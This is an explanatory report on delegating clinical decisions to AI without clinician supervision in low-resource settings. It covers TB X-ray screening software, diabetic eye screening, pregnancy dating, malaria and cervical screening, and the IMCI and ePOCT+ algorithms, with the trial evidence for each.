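# Delegating Clinical Decisions to AI Without Supervision in Low-Resource Health Care

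## Who makes clinical decisions where doctors are scarce, and what "without supervision" means

Delegating a clinical decision to an AI system means letting the system's output determine a patient's care, such as whether she goes to hospital, which test she has or what medicine she takes home. In rich countries, a doctor usually reviews the output before it affects the patient. Elsewhere, there is often no doctor available, and a nurse, clinical officer or community health worker sees the patient alone, or nobody does. Health researchers call a place a low-resource setting when trained clinicians, tests, medicines or infrastructure are too scarce to provide standard care.

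Most medical AI in these places is decision support, meaning software that advises a health worker, who makes the decision. An AI system's decision is unsupervised if it takes effect on a patient's care before a qualified clinician has reviewed that case. Researchers have mostly tested decision support, and their results do not necessarily apply to software acting alone, because a person in those studies could always reject the advice.

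### A visit to a clinic in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a routine visit to one of them. Suppose the patient is a forty-year-old man with a fever and a cough that has lasted three weeks. A clinical officer, who is not a doctor, sees him. In Kenya, clinical officers study for three years and spend a fourth as supervised interns, then treat patients of every age with every kind of complaint. The visit starts with the man's vital signs and main complaint. The officer takes his history, examines him, orders laboratory tests, makes a diagnosis and writes a plan, which may be a prescription or a referral to a hospital.

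Clinical officers make all these decisions quickly. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial of decision support in the same clinics. The decisions also soon become hard to reverse. When Penda was designing its own advice software, it considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the officer had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to take that back. Agweyu and colleagues also note that clinical officers often face complex decisions with no senior colleague to consult.

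Outside the cities, the man might see a community health worker instead of a clinical officer. Community health workers are local people with short training who give basic care and refer patients on, but the job title covers people with very different preparation. Nigeria's community health extension workers train for about three years, as long as a Kenyan clinical officer spends in class, while many others have no formal clinical training. In response to this gap, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study of whether AI could help such workers in Rwanda. The man might also go to an informal provider, someone who treats patients from outside the official health system. In rural Bangladesh, over 75% of people go to an informal provider first, according to an earlier review cited in *Facilitators and barriers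 to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the shortage is only half the problem

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a research programme that measures illness and death worldwide, also estimates how many health workers each country has. The figures below are per 10,000 people in 2023 and come from *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026).

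| | Doctors | Nurses | Community health workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| Nigeria | 1.7 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Rwanda | 9.5 | 11.9 | 34.6 |
| India | 10.5 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| High-income countries | 36.5 | 121.8 | 0.1 |

The first row agrees with the 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people that Agweyu and colleagues give for the region, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The row's figure is equivalent to one doctor for about 3,400 people, while high-income countries have one for about 270. The national figures are uncertain (the uncertainty interval for Kenya's doctors runs from 1.3 to 6.6). They also leave out clinical officers, whom the GBD collaborators count under "other health workers", so the table understates how many people in Kenya can make a diagnosis.

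The shortage persists even though many trained health workers are unemployed. In *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) reports that its African region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, 46% of the number it needs, while 943,000 trained workers had no job.

More staff would help the people who never reach care, but they are the smaller group among those who die of treatable conditions. In *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) compared the share of patients who died from 61 conditions in 137 low- and middle-income countries with the share in 23 high-income countries. After excluding deaths that public health measures could have prevented, they estimated that good health care would have averted 8.6 million deaths in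 2016. Using household surveys, they attributed 5.0 million of those deaths to people who had used health services and 3.6 million to people who had not. The first group's share, 58%, is the source of the common statement that about 60% of such deaths occur among people who had already reached care.

Better clinical decisions could prevent some of the 5.0 million deaths, but the study doesn't show how many. Kruk and colleagues attributed every excess death among people who used care to poor quality, whether the clinician missed the diagnosis or the patient never came back for the second course of treatment. For chronic diseases such as diabetes, they counted a single visit to a health facility in the past year as using care. Nobody observes the death rate of people who don't use care, so they assumed one, taken from the worse-performing countries in each region.

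Still, AI's role would differ between the two groups. It would have to stand in for an absent health worker for the 3.6 million, and improve on or overrule the health worker who was present for the 5.0 million.

### Three kinds of system

If the clinical officer suspects tuberculosis and sends the man for a chest X-ray, several kinds of software could affect what happens next. They differ in how thoroughly anyone can check them beforehand.

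An image classifier gives the film a score, say from 0 to 100, for how closely it resembles films of people with tuberculosis. Its developers train it on many films for which they know the correct answer. It does one narrow job, and it is fairly simple to test by running it on new films with known answers and counting the mistakes.

A rule-based clinical algorithm is a decision tree written by experts. For example, it might tell a health worker to order a sputum test if a cough has lasted more than two weeks, and to start treatment if the test is positive. Anyone can inspect every branch before the algorithm is used with patients, and the same answers always lead to the same advice. Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic medical record in 2019 and 2020. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose within 12 months from a national baseline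 of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also pursuing other quality improvements. The trees covered too few of the problems patients came in with. Agweyu and colleagues report that such systems elsewhere have suffered from rigid logic and from the amount of data staff must type in.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that answers questions and drafts plans in ordinary language. It can work from the officer's notes as written, about any complaint. Penda's current tool, AI Consult, sends the notes and a summary of relevant clinical guidelines to an LLM (at the time of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o). The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no action is needed. Yellow means there is advice the officer may open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the officer must view and acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes the decision.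 Because an LLM can respond to such a wide range of notes, no one can list in advance everything it might produce and check each possibility. LLMs can also invent content, and most of their training text comes from high-income health systems, so their advice may be poorly suited to local diseases and supplies.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

The man's X-ray score of 62 counts as positive and triggers an action only if it is above a threshold that someone has to set. At a given threshold, the test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

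In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 people with long-lasting coughs have tuberculosis. With the threshold at 40, the software flags 90 of the 100 people with tuberculosis and clears 720 of the 900 others, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. It misses 10 cases and raises 180 false alarms. With the threshold at 70, it flags 70 of the people with tuberculosis and clears 855 of the others. Sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity rises to 95%, with 30 missed cases and 45 false alarms. The man who scored 62 tests positive at the first threshold and negative at the second.

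The better threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Finding 20 more cases may justify 135 extra false alarms if a flag leads to a sputum test, but perhaps not if it leads straight to months of drugs.

How often a flag is correct depends as much on the mix of patients as on the software. Suppose the software is used at the lower threshold in a village where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, it finds 9 of the 10 and raises 198 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in twenty is correct, compared with one in three in the first group.

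A clinician who looks at each case can dismiss some of the false alarms and catch some of the misses. Without one, whoever sets the threshold has in effect decided every case in advance. An LLM may have no numerical threshold to set. Penda tuned its red alerts by rewriting the instructions and worked examples it gave the model. It made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert, because no examination is complete without them. Gaps in the history had set off so many red alerts in early testing that heeding them all would have drastically changed how officers keep notes, so Penda had to be more lenient about those. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians may begin to ignore the alerts if the threshold is too low.

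### Four degrees of human oversight

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI distinguish three ways people can oversee a system, and other writers add a fourth. An AI system can read the same chest X-ray under any of the four.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output, or can change it, before it takes effect. If the software scores the man's film 62, a clinician looks at both the film and the score, and she must sign before anyone acts on the result.

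With a human on the loop, people design the system and monitor its performance but don't approve each case. The system sends the man for a sputum test at once, based on his score of 62. A radiologist in the capital reviews a sample of films every month, which may include his, and can change the threshold or stop the system if errors increase.

A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, where, and for what. A health ministry might permit the software to read adults' films in forty named clinics, forbid its use on children, and keep the power to withdraw it. Nobody at the ministry sees the man's film. This degree of supervision can be combined with the others, since the ministry can also require a clinician in the loop.

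Humans are out of the loop when nobody can step in, either because no one has the expertise or because events move too fast. The machine scores the film and prints a referral slip, and the man acts on it.

Only the first arrangement has a clinician review the score before anyone acts on it. In the radiologist's and the ministry's cases, people supervise the system but not its decision about this man. Much of the argument over delegation is about whether supervising the system can be enough.

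### Nobody there, or nobody able to judge

"Human in the loop" leaves open who the human is, and this gives "unsupervised" two meanings.

In its plainer sense, "without supervision" means that no health worker is present, as when a man at home types his symptoms into a phone, is told he can wait, and does. It can also mean that a health worker is present, and may even approve the output, but lacks the training to judge whether it is right. For example, a community health worker whose phone shows a score of 62 and the words "tuberculosis likely" can accept or reject the result but has no grounds for doing either.

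Whether someone is qualified depends on the decision as well as the diploma. A Nairobi clinical officer is well placed to judge an alert about an unnecessary antibiotic, an example Korom and colleagues give. But if the officer was never taught to read X-rays, he is no better placed than a community health worker to judge an AI's score for one.

No one seems to have counted how often each situation arises. In organised health care, though, the second must be far more common, because that is where programmes are putting the software. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a global health organisation's survey of work with LLMs in poorer countries, describes tools for frontline workers. One is a chatbot meant to answer questions in Hindi and Telugu about anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes in pregnancy. It is for India's Accredited Social Health Activists,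 more than a million community health workers who care for about 25 million rural pregnant women. Mu and colleagues write that China's health authorities promote diagnostic software for village doctors and want it throughout primary care by 2030. The second situation is also more likely because of staffing, since sub-Saharan Africa has three community health workers and five nurses for every doctor.

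Formally, all of these tools are decision support, because a health worker makes the final decision. PATH itself lists limited local capacity for oversight among the risks. A rule that a human must approve every output would be easy to satisfy in a village where the only person available is the community health worker using the tool, but it would not protect patients any better.

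## Decisions that rest on reading an image or a test

In some screening programmes, software already uses a single image to decide what happens to a person next, before any clinician looks at the case. The best-established example is the chest X-ray for tuberculosis (TB), where the software's score determines who has a sputum test. Software that reads eye photographs of people with diabetes works similarly. Developers have also built software that dates a pregnancy from ultrasound, finds malaria parasites in blood and recognises precancer of the cervix, but with these a nurse or midwife usually plays a larger part in what follows.

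### From chest X-ray to sputum test

Software that scores chest X-rays for TB is usually called computer-aided detection. Min, Halton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scanned* that it can help where there are few radiologists and that it gives results immediately.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in Tondo, a district of Manila, that moved the decision about who needed a sputum test from people to software. Until November 2022, radiologists on site referred 35% of the people screened. The project then installed a program called CAD4TB and sent anyone who scored above a threshold for the test. Staff chose the first threshold so that the program would refer the same share of people as the radiologists had. In about a year they screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases of TB. At one check, eight months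 after an early adjustment, the program was referring about a third of people, and roughly one in seven of those had TB.

Somebody still has to take the X-ray and collect the sputum, but that person doesn't need to know how to read a film. In north-east Nigeria, teams took portable X-ray machines that run without mains electricity to remote communities, where AI software helped trained health workers choose whom to test for tuberculosis. Vijayan, Nair and colleagues (2026), who all work for Qure.ai, a company that sells such software, describe this work in *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*. The health workers formally made the decision, but any who couldn't read X-rays had little to base it on except the software's result.

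AI-assisted TB screening has spread well beyond pilot projects. In March 2026, the head of the Global Fund, which finances TB programmes in poorer countries, said the screening was running in more than 22 of the countries it supports, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). In South Africa, a programme that includes such screening had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024, according to a Stop TB Partnership figure cited in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026).

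### What a mistake costs

Suppose software screens 1,000 people for TB and 50 of them have it, close to the share in Tondo. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which Vijayan and colleagues give as WHO's minimum for this kind of tool. (WHO updated its targets for screening tests in August 2025.) The software would flag 45 of the 50 people with TB and 285 of the 950 without it, so only about one flag in seven would be correct, as in Manila.

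All 330 people then have a sputum test. For a new class of portable molecular tests, WHO gives a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 97.6%. If the test's errors are unrelated to the software's, the test detects 38 of the 45 people who have TB and is wrongly positive for 7 of the 285 who don't. So 45 people start treatment, and 38 of them, about five in six, have TB.

For most people, then, a false positive means a wait and a sputum sample, and the programme has to run one extra test. A false negative is more serious because the person goes home with an infectious disease that can kill, perhaps believing she doesn't have it. In the example, the software clears 670 people, including 5 who have TB. Only people with positive results get the sputum test, and nobody looks at the other 670 films again, so a missed case can be caught only if the person comes back.

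### What WHO allows the software to replace

WHO has recommended this use since 2021 for people aged 15 and over in populations where it advises TB screening. It says the software "may be used in place of human readers for interpreting digital chest X-rays", both for screening, which looks for disease in people who may feel well, and for triage, which sorts people who already have symptoms. The recommendation is conditional, so programmes have to judge whether it suits their circumstances, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

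WHO (2025) kept the recommendation, with the same wording and age limit, in a later guideline on TB and related illnesses. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), whose literature search ran to August 2026, presents it as current.

The main change in 2025 was in which products qualify. WHO had based its original recommendation on the accuracy of three programs, and many more had since come onto the market. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation. FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva, ran the programs on its own validation platform, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results. Six products met the standard, according to WHO's June 2025 announcement, which EATG, a European HIV patients' organisation, republished as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

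The phrase "in place of human readers" covers only reading the film. The same announcement says that people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works at WHO, adds that the software isn't meant to be used alone as a diagnostic test and belongs in a process with appropriate clinical oversight. The software may therefore decide who gives sputum for testing, but not who takes months of antibiotics.

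That arrangement only works if patients can get a confirmatory test, which is becoming more likely. In March 2026, WHO recommended tests that can be run near the patient on battery power and give a result in less than an hour. They cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests, according to WHO's statement on allAfrica. WHO also recommended tongue swabs for adults and adolescents who can't cough up sputum. Until then, these patients had no sample to give after a positive X-ray.

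The recommendation still does not cover children under 15. Adults with TB often have cavities in their lungs, whereas children more often have swollen lymph nodes in the chest or faint changes that are harder to see. Nguyen and colleagues warn that programs trained on adults' films could miss more cases in children. For children in close contact with someone who has TB, WHO's *Tools for systematic screening for TB disease among children and adolescents* recommends checking for symptoms, taking a chest X-ray, or both, but a clinic that chooses the X-ray needs a person to read it.

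*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in nine Brazilian cities in which software advises general practitioners rather than replacing them. The doctor reads the X-ray and records her findings before she sees the software's score, and can then revise her reading. The researchers expect to publish results by January 2027. The results will show whether the advice makes doctors more accurate, which is a different question from how well the software would do if no doctor read the X-ray.

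### Whom the software misses and whom it refers needlessly

The better programs generally find about as many cases as human readers do. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people with symptoms in five countries where CAD4TB reached a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70.3%. In *Bridging the analog divide*, a program called Genki did better than local human readers even when reading photographs of printed films, although the researchers took those photographs under highly controlled conditions.

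The choice of software matters a great deal. When researchers in South Africa compared 12 commercial products, each set to find about 90% of TB cases, specificity ranged from 32.5% to 67.7%. Among 950 people without TB, the least specific product would flag about 640 for a needless test, and the most specific would flag about 310.

Accuracy also varies widely between patients, which averages don't show. HIV is the most worrying case because TB leaves less typical marks on the lungs when advanced infection has weakened the immune system. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues cite, the software found 90% of TB cases among people without HIV and 82% among people with it. Its specificity, the share of people without TB whom it correctly cleared, was also lower in people with HIV, at 65% compared with 72% in the rest. A pooled analysis of three products found that HIV lowered the sensitivity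 of two by about 13 percentage points and had no clear effect on the third.

The software more often wrongly flags people who have had TB before, because the disease leaves scars that can look like active infection. In the South African comparison, one program correctly cleared 87.3% of people who had never had TB but only 37.3% of those who had, a group that included some people still on treatment. The software would therefore send most former patients for another test each time they came for screening.

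In some studies the software also misses a larger share of cases in women than in men. One study found a sensitivity of 88% in women and 98% in men, but the size and direction of the gap vary between products and places.

Better software could not remove all of these errors, since some people with TB have a normal-looking X-ray. In a rural South African survey, expert radiologists judged the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed TB to be normal. Chen and colleagues conclude that a negative score should never delay a sputum test that a patient otherwise needs. A programme could follow that advice and still let the software decide for most people, as long as certain groups, such as people with advanced HIV, got a sputum test whatever their score. The health worker would then need to know who belonged to those groups.

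Programmes often can't tell how many cases they are missing, because they rarely test people whom the software has cleared. Even the sputum test can miss TB. In one study of people living with a TB patient, a routine test on a single sample found only 7 of the 23 who had the disease at the start. Further samples or follow-up found TB in more than 30% of the people with a high X-ray score and a negative first test. A health worker who treats the first negative sputum test as proof that the software was wrong will sometimes send a sick person home.

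There is still little evidence that patients end up healthier. Nguyen and colleagues found little on cure, survival or quality of life, and they doubt that more accurate reading will help where referral and treatment work badly. The more favourable reports often come from companies with a financial interest in the results. Vijayan and colleagues, who work for Qure.ai, cite research in which fewer patients dropped out and more received treatment when AI read the films than when people did. Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues (2025), in *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding*, report better results with AI than with conventional screening in Tamil Nadu, India. Several of them work for DeepTek, another vendor, and they compared the AI results with those from other districts, which may also have differed in other ways.

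### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it affects more than a hundred million people and is a leading cause of blindness in adults. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye checks even if they see well.

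A nurse or technician photographs the back of each eye with a special camera. Software then reports whether the patient has disease serious enough to need an eye specialist, or reports that the photographs are too poor to judge. If the system is autonomous, no clinician reviews the photographs before the patient hears the result. Patients who test positive are referred to a specialist, and those who test negative go home until their next check.

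Abràmoff and colleagues tested such a system in ordinary primary care offices in the United States. The software, then called IDx-DR, screened 900 patients with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96.1% of them. Kim and colleagues recount that this led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise its first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's interpretation. In 2019, Bellemo and colleagues tested a different system in a Zambian screening programme and measured a sensitivity of 92.25% and a specificity of 89.04%. Neither study measured whether the software's reading of photographs helped anyone keep their sight.

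On the Zambian figures, if 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes need a specialist, the software finds 92 of them and misses 8. It also refers 99 people who don't need to go, so about half of all referrals are unnecessary. In TB screening the next step is a quick test, often at the same site, but for eye disease it's an examination by a specialist who may be a day's travel away, and the patient usually pays for the trip. A missed case is somewhat less dangerous than in TB, because the disease isn't infectious and usually progresses slowly. If the patient is checked again, the disease may still be caught in time.

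Having a specialist look at the photographs could prevent many of the wasted journeys. Kim and colleagues describe a service at Stanford University in which specialists reviewed the AI's readings, achieving a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. At that specificity, 16 of the same 1,000 people would be referred unnecessarily, instead of 99. The comparison is rough because the patients and cameras were different. Where specialists are scarce, patients may lose touch with the clinic while waiting for the review.

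A randomised trial in Rwanda measured the effect of that delay. Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake in a Low-Resource Setting*, enrolled 275 adults whose photographs the software had flagged for referral. Half received their referral advice at once, and the other half received it three to five days later, after human graders had read the photographs. Within 30 days, 51.5% of the first group had gone to the referral clinic, compared with 39.6% of the second.

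This trial comes closer than most trials of medical AI to testing an unsupervised decision, because people in the immediate group could act on the software's result before any human had graded their pictures. Both groups had the same software and cameras, so the benefit came from speed, and it was modest. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and nearly half the people who got their results immediately still hadn't gone to the referral clinic after a month. The trial counted these visits, which don't guarantee treatment.

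Kim and colleagues report a similar result from a trial in young Americans with diabetes, in which autonomous AI raised the share who completed their eye screening to 100%. On-the-spot screening removes the need for a separate appointment, which many patients miss, but anyone who screens positive must still see a specialist.

### Pregnancy, malaria and the cervix

Software can estimate how many weeks and days pregnant a woman is from an ultrasound scan that takes little skill to perform. A midwife or nurse moves a hand-held probe across the woman's abdomen in a fixed pattern, without having to find any part of the fetus on the screen, and the software makes its estimate from the video. Usually no one at the clinic could check the estimate, because no one there can measure a fetus by ultrasound.

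*Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps* (Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this approach with 400 women in Zambia and the United States. Between about 14 and 28 weeks of pregnancy, untrained users with the software misjudged gestational age by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for expert sonographers using standard equipment.

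The estimate affects care only through the later decisions that depend on it. If a woman goes into labour early, the midwife uses it to decide whether to send her to a hospital that can care for a premature baby. If the estimate is several weeks too high, the midwife could mistake a premature birth for a normal one and keep the mother at a clinic without the right equipment. If it is too low, staff may not realise that a pregnancy is overdue, or may send a woman on a long journey she doesn't need. An error of three days would rarely change any of these decisions, but an occasional large error is dangerous and may not show in the average error.

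To diagnose malaria, a technician traditionally looks for parasites in a stained drop of blood under a microscope. Automated microscopes instead photograph the slide, and software counts the parasites and may identify the species. A patient who tests positive usually gets malaria drugs during the same visit. If the result is a false positive, the drugs are unnecessary but fairly safe, and the greater danger is that the real cause of the fever, such as pneumonia, may go untreated. A false negative can leave malaria untreated, which can kill a young child within days. A trained technician could recheck the slide before treatment, but a clinic that has one has less need for the software.

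Many clinics instead use rapid tests, which show a line on a strip if the blood contains a protein from the parasite. Community health workers can learn to read these strips in a short course. A phone app can read a photograph of the strip, which may help with faint lines and record-keeping, but the difficult part is detecting the protein, and the strip does that without the app. Some malaria parasites don't make the protein that the most common tests detect, so the app can't identify these infections from a photograph of the strip.

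Screening for cervical precancer can lead straight to a procedure. A nurse applies dilute vinegar to the cervix, which turns abnormal tissue white, and takes a photograph. Software then estimates whether the woman has changes that could become cancer. WHO prefers to start with a test for the human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, so the photograph is most useful for deciding which women with the virus need treatment. In many programmes the nurse treats them at the same visit by destroying the abnormal tissue with heat, because women often don't return for a second visit.

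In cervical screening, a false positive means an unnecessary procedure, usually with minor side effects. A false negative leaves a precancer untreated, and the woman's next screening may be five or more years away. Only the nurse, who has seen the cervix herself and carries out the treatment, can review the result. But the software is supposed to improve on her visual assessment, so it isn't obvious when she should overrule it.

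### Why these decisions are easier to delegate

All five tasks involve answering a narrow question about a standard kind of input, so testers can count a program's mistakes on stored images before it affects any patient. This requires a reference standard, an accepted way to establish the right answer. The tasks differ more in what happens after a positive result.

| Decision | Reference standard | Check between a positive result and treatment |
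|---|---|---|
| TB on a chest X-ray | Molecular sputum test or culture | Sputum test |
| Referral for diabetic eye disease | Expert graders | Specialist's examination |
| Length of pregnancy | Early-pregnancy scan | Midwife's judgement when a decision depends on the date |
| Malaria on a blood slide | Expert microscopists or a genetic test | Usually none |
| Cervical precancer | Biopsy | Nurse's own examination, if she treats at the same visit |

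Reference standards are less reliable than they look. For eye disease, the standard is expert opinion, and experts disagree. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the same reading by an algorithm could count as correct or as a mistake, depending on which expert the researchers asked. For TB, researchers often have no sputum result for people with normal chest X-rays. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated share of people with TB and the software's apparent accuracy both depended on what the researchers assumed about people they hadn't tested. The estimated share ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%.

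TB and eye screening differ most clearly from malaria diagnosis in that a test or a specialist checks a positive result before treatment. Because this check catches most false alarms, a programme can accept many of them in order to miss fewer cases. With malaria, the software's reading can lead directly to a prescription, so the same share of false alarms would do more harm. A person whom the software wrongly clears gets no such check and depends on the next round of screening, or on a health worker who takes her symptoms seriously despite the result.

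Software that answers a narrow question also works better for some patients than for others. TB software works well for sorting large numbers of people who mostly have healthy lungs. Chen and colleagues report that among hospital patients in Lima, many of whom had other lung problems, one program still found about 91% of TB cases but correctly cleared only 32% to 44% of the patients without TB. The man in the Nairobi clinic, with his fever and three weeks of coughing, is somewhere between those groups. If the software clears his X-ray, he probably doesn't have TB, but he is still ill, and someone has to work out why and decide how to treat him.

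## Decisions about urgency, diagnosis and treatment

Deciding what to do for a sick person requires more information than reading an X-ray, including a history, an examination, often a test, and some idea of whether the person can reach a hospital.

Suppose a mother brings her two-year-old daughter to a rural dispensary in Tanzania. The girl has been hot for two days and has a cough. Somebody has to decide whether she is in danger, whether to send her to hospital, which illness to treat and whether to give an antibiotic. Software can suggest an answer to each question, but it can't count the girl's breaths or prick her finger, so it has only the information that a health worker or the mother enters.

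### From danger signs to treatment

Health workers in more than 100 countries already have a rule-based algorithm, Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), for children like her. WHO and UNICEF introduced it in the 1990s, and many clinics still use it on paper. The chart booklet, WHO's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* (2014), matches the worker's findings to coloured boxes. Pink generally means urgent referral, yellow means treatment at the clinic, and green usually means care at home. The steps for this girl are below, with the decision that software could take at each step in italics.

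1. The worker asks whether the girl can drink, whether she vomits everything and whether she has had convulsions, and checks that she isn't convulsing, lethargic or unconscious. Any one of these danger signs puts her in a pink box. *Is this an emergency?*
2. Because she has a cough, the worker counts her breaths for one minute and examines her chest. At her age, 40 breaths or more is fast. Fast breathing, or a chest that pulls inwards as she breathes, counts as pneumonia, and the treatment is five days of amoxicillin, an antibiotic. Without these signs she has a cough or cold and gets no antibiotic for it. *Does she need an antibiotic?*
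3. Because she has a fever, the worker checks for a stiff neck, which is another reason for urgent referral. If nothing so far is severe, the girl has a malaria test. In areas of low malaria risk, she has it only if her fever has no other obvious cause. *Which test does she need, and which illness should the worker treat?*
4. If any box is pink, the worker gives the first doses of treatment and sends her to hospital. *Should she go, and what should she have before she leaves?*
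5. If she goes home, the worker tells her mother which signs mean she must come back at once and when to return for a check. *When should someone see her again?*

If the girl is drinking and alert, breathes 44 times a minute and tests negative for malaria, then under these rules she has pneumonia and goes home with amoxicillin. The worker has very little left to decide after counting her breaths.

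### What each decision needs, and which mistakes last

Urgency depends on a few signs that a mother can report and a health worker can see. A family whose child is wrongly referred as an emergency loses a day and the cost of the journey, but a child wrongly sent home may be beyond help by the next morning. WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for the Sick Child in the Community* (2014) reflects this difference in its instructions for community health workers. A worker who finds a danger sign in a feverish child skips the malaria test, because losing time matters more than giving an unnecessary dose. She gives a dose of malaria medicine (a suppository if the child can't swallow) and refers the child.

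Deciding whether to refer a child takes more information than deciding how urgent her case is. Referral also depends on how far away the hospital is, whether it has oxygen, and whether the mother can pay for the journey and leave her other children. The mother knows most of this and the worker knows some of it, but none of it appears in the girl's symptoms. A family can turn back from an unnecessary trip, but if a child who needs the hospital isn't referred, someone has to notice in time that she is getting worse.

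The worker needs the examination and the test result to choose a diagnosis. She can correct a wrong diagnosis if she sees the girl again, so a follow-up visit makes the first decision safer. The greater risk is that she stops looking after one positive result. A girl with malaria can also have pneumonia, so under IMCI the worker records every classification that applies.

Wrongly withholding an antibiotic puts the child at risk, though the worker can still start the drug when the child returns. An unnecessary course seldom does a child serious harm, but many such courses across a country help bacteria become resistant, which puts other patients at risk and cannot be reversed by stopping one child's treatment.

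### The algorithm on a tablet

Health workers often skip steps in the paper charts for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI). ePOCT+ is an electronic algorithm that guides a nurse or clinical officer through the whole visit and proposes diagnoses and treatments. It uses fixed rules, not a trained AI model. In *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*, Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it from the IMCI charts, national guidelines and research on which signs predict that a child will get worse.

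The ePOCT+ rules first identify children who may be severely ill, at the risk of some false alarms. The strict criteria for antibiotics come after that step, because withholding one is safer once severe illness is unlikely. In several branches, the worker has to run a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. Under the paper guidelines, the girl's 44 breaths a minute were enough for amoxicillin. With ePOCT+, a child with a cough may have a CRP test first, and a low result can count against an antibiotic.

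As with X-ray scores, a raised CRP result is more often correct in a group where more children need treatment. Children with other health problems are more likely to need an antibiotic, so a lower cut-off makes sense for them, and the design of ePOCT+ allows for one.

People made these choices long before the girl fell ill. In Tanzania and Rwanda, panels of clinical experts discussed the new or disputed branches one at a time and settled them by majority vote.

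### Fewer antibiotics, and similar recovery

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of ePOCT+. The researchers randomly assigned 20 health facilities in Tanzania to use it and 20 to continue usual care, and enrolled 44,306 visits by children under 15. Workers with ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of first visits, compared with 70.1% in the other facilities. A week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the other group had not improved or had been hospitalized unexpectedly. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than about a tenth in that risk. Deaths were too rare to compare, with 9 in one group and 11 in the other.

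The antibiotic figures probably overstate the tool's effect. They come from the workers' own records and leave out nearly a quarter of visits, which workers handled without the tool. When Tan, Kavishe and colleagues assumed that every child with no recorded treatment had received an antibiotic, the gap between facilities with and without the tool shrank from 46 percentage points to 34. Observers also sat in on 450 visits during the trial. They saw antibiotics prescribed to 37.3% of children in ePOCT+ facilities and 76.4% in the others, according to *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (2024), which is still a large effect. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (2026) reports that in the same visits, 81.9% of antibiotic decisions were appropriate with ePOCT+ and 51.4% without it.

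More important for delegation, the observers also found that workers with ePOCT+ checked on average only 46.4% of the main symptoms and signs, compared with 26.3% in the other facilities. Many clinicians who tried the tool during its development didn't always measure breathing rates. Workers who couldn't enter an estimate might get stuck or make up a number, so the developers allowed estimates, with a warning. If a worker guesses 36 breaths a minute for a girl who is taking 44, the tool will apply its rules correctly but give the wrong answer.

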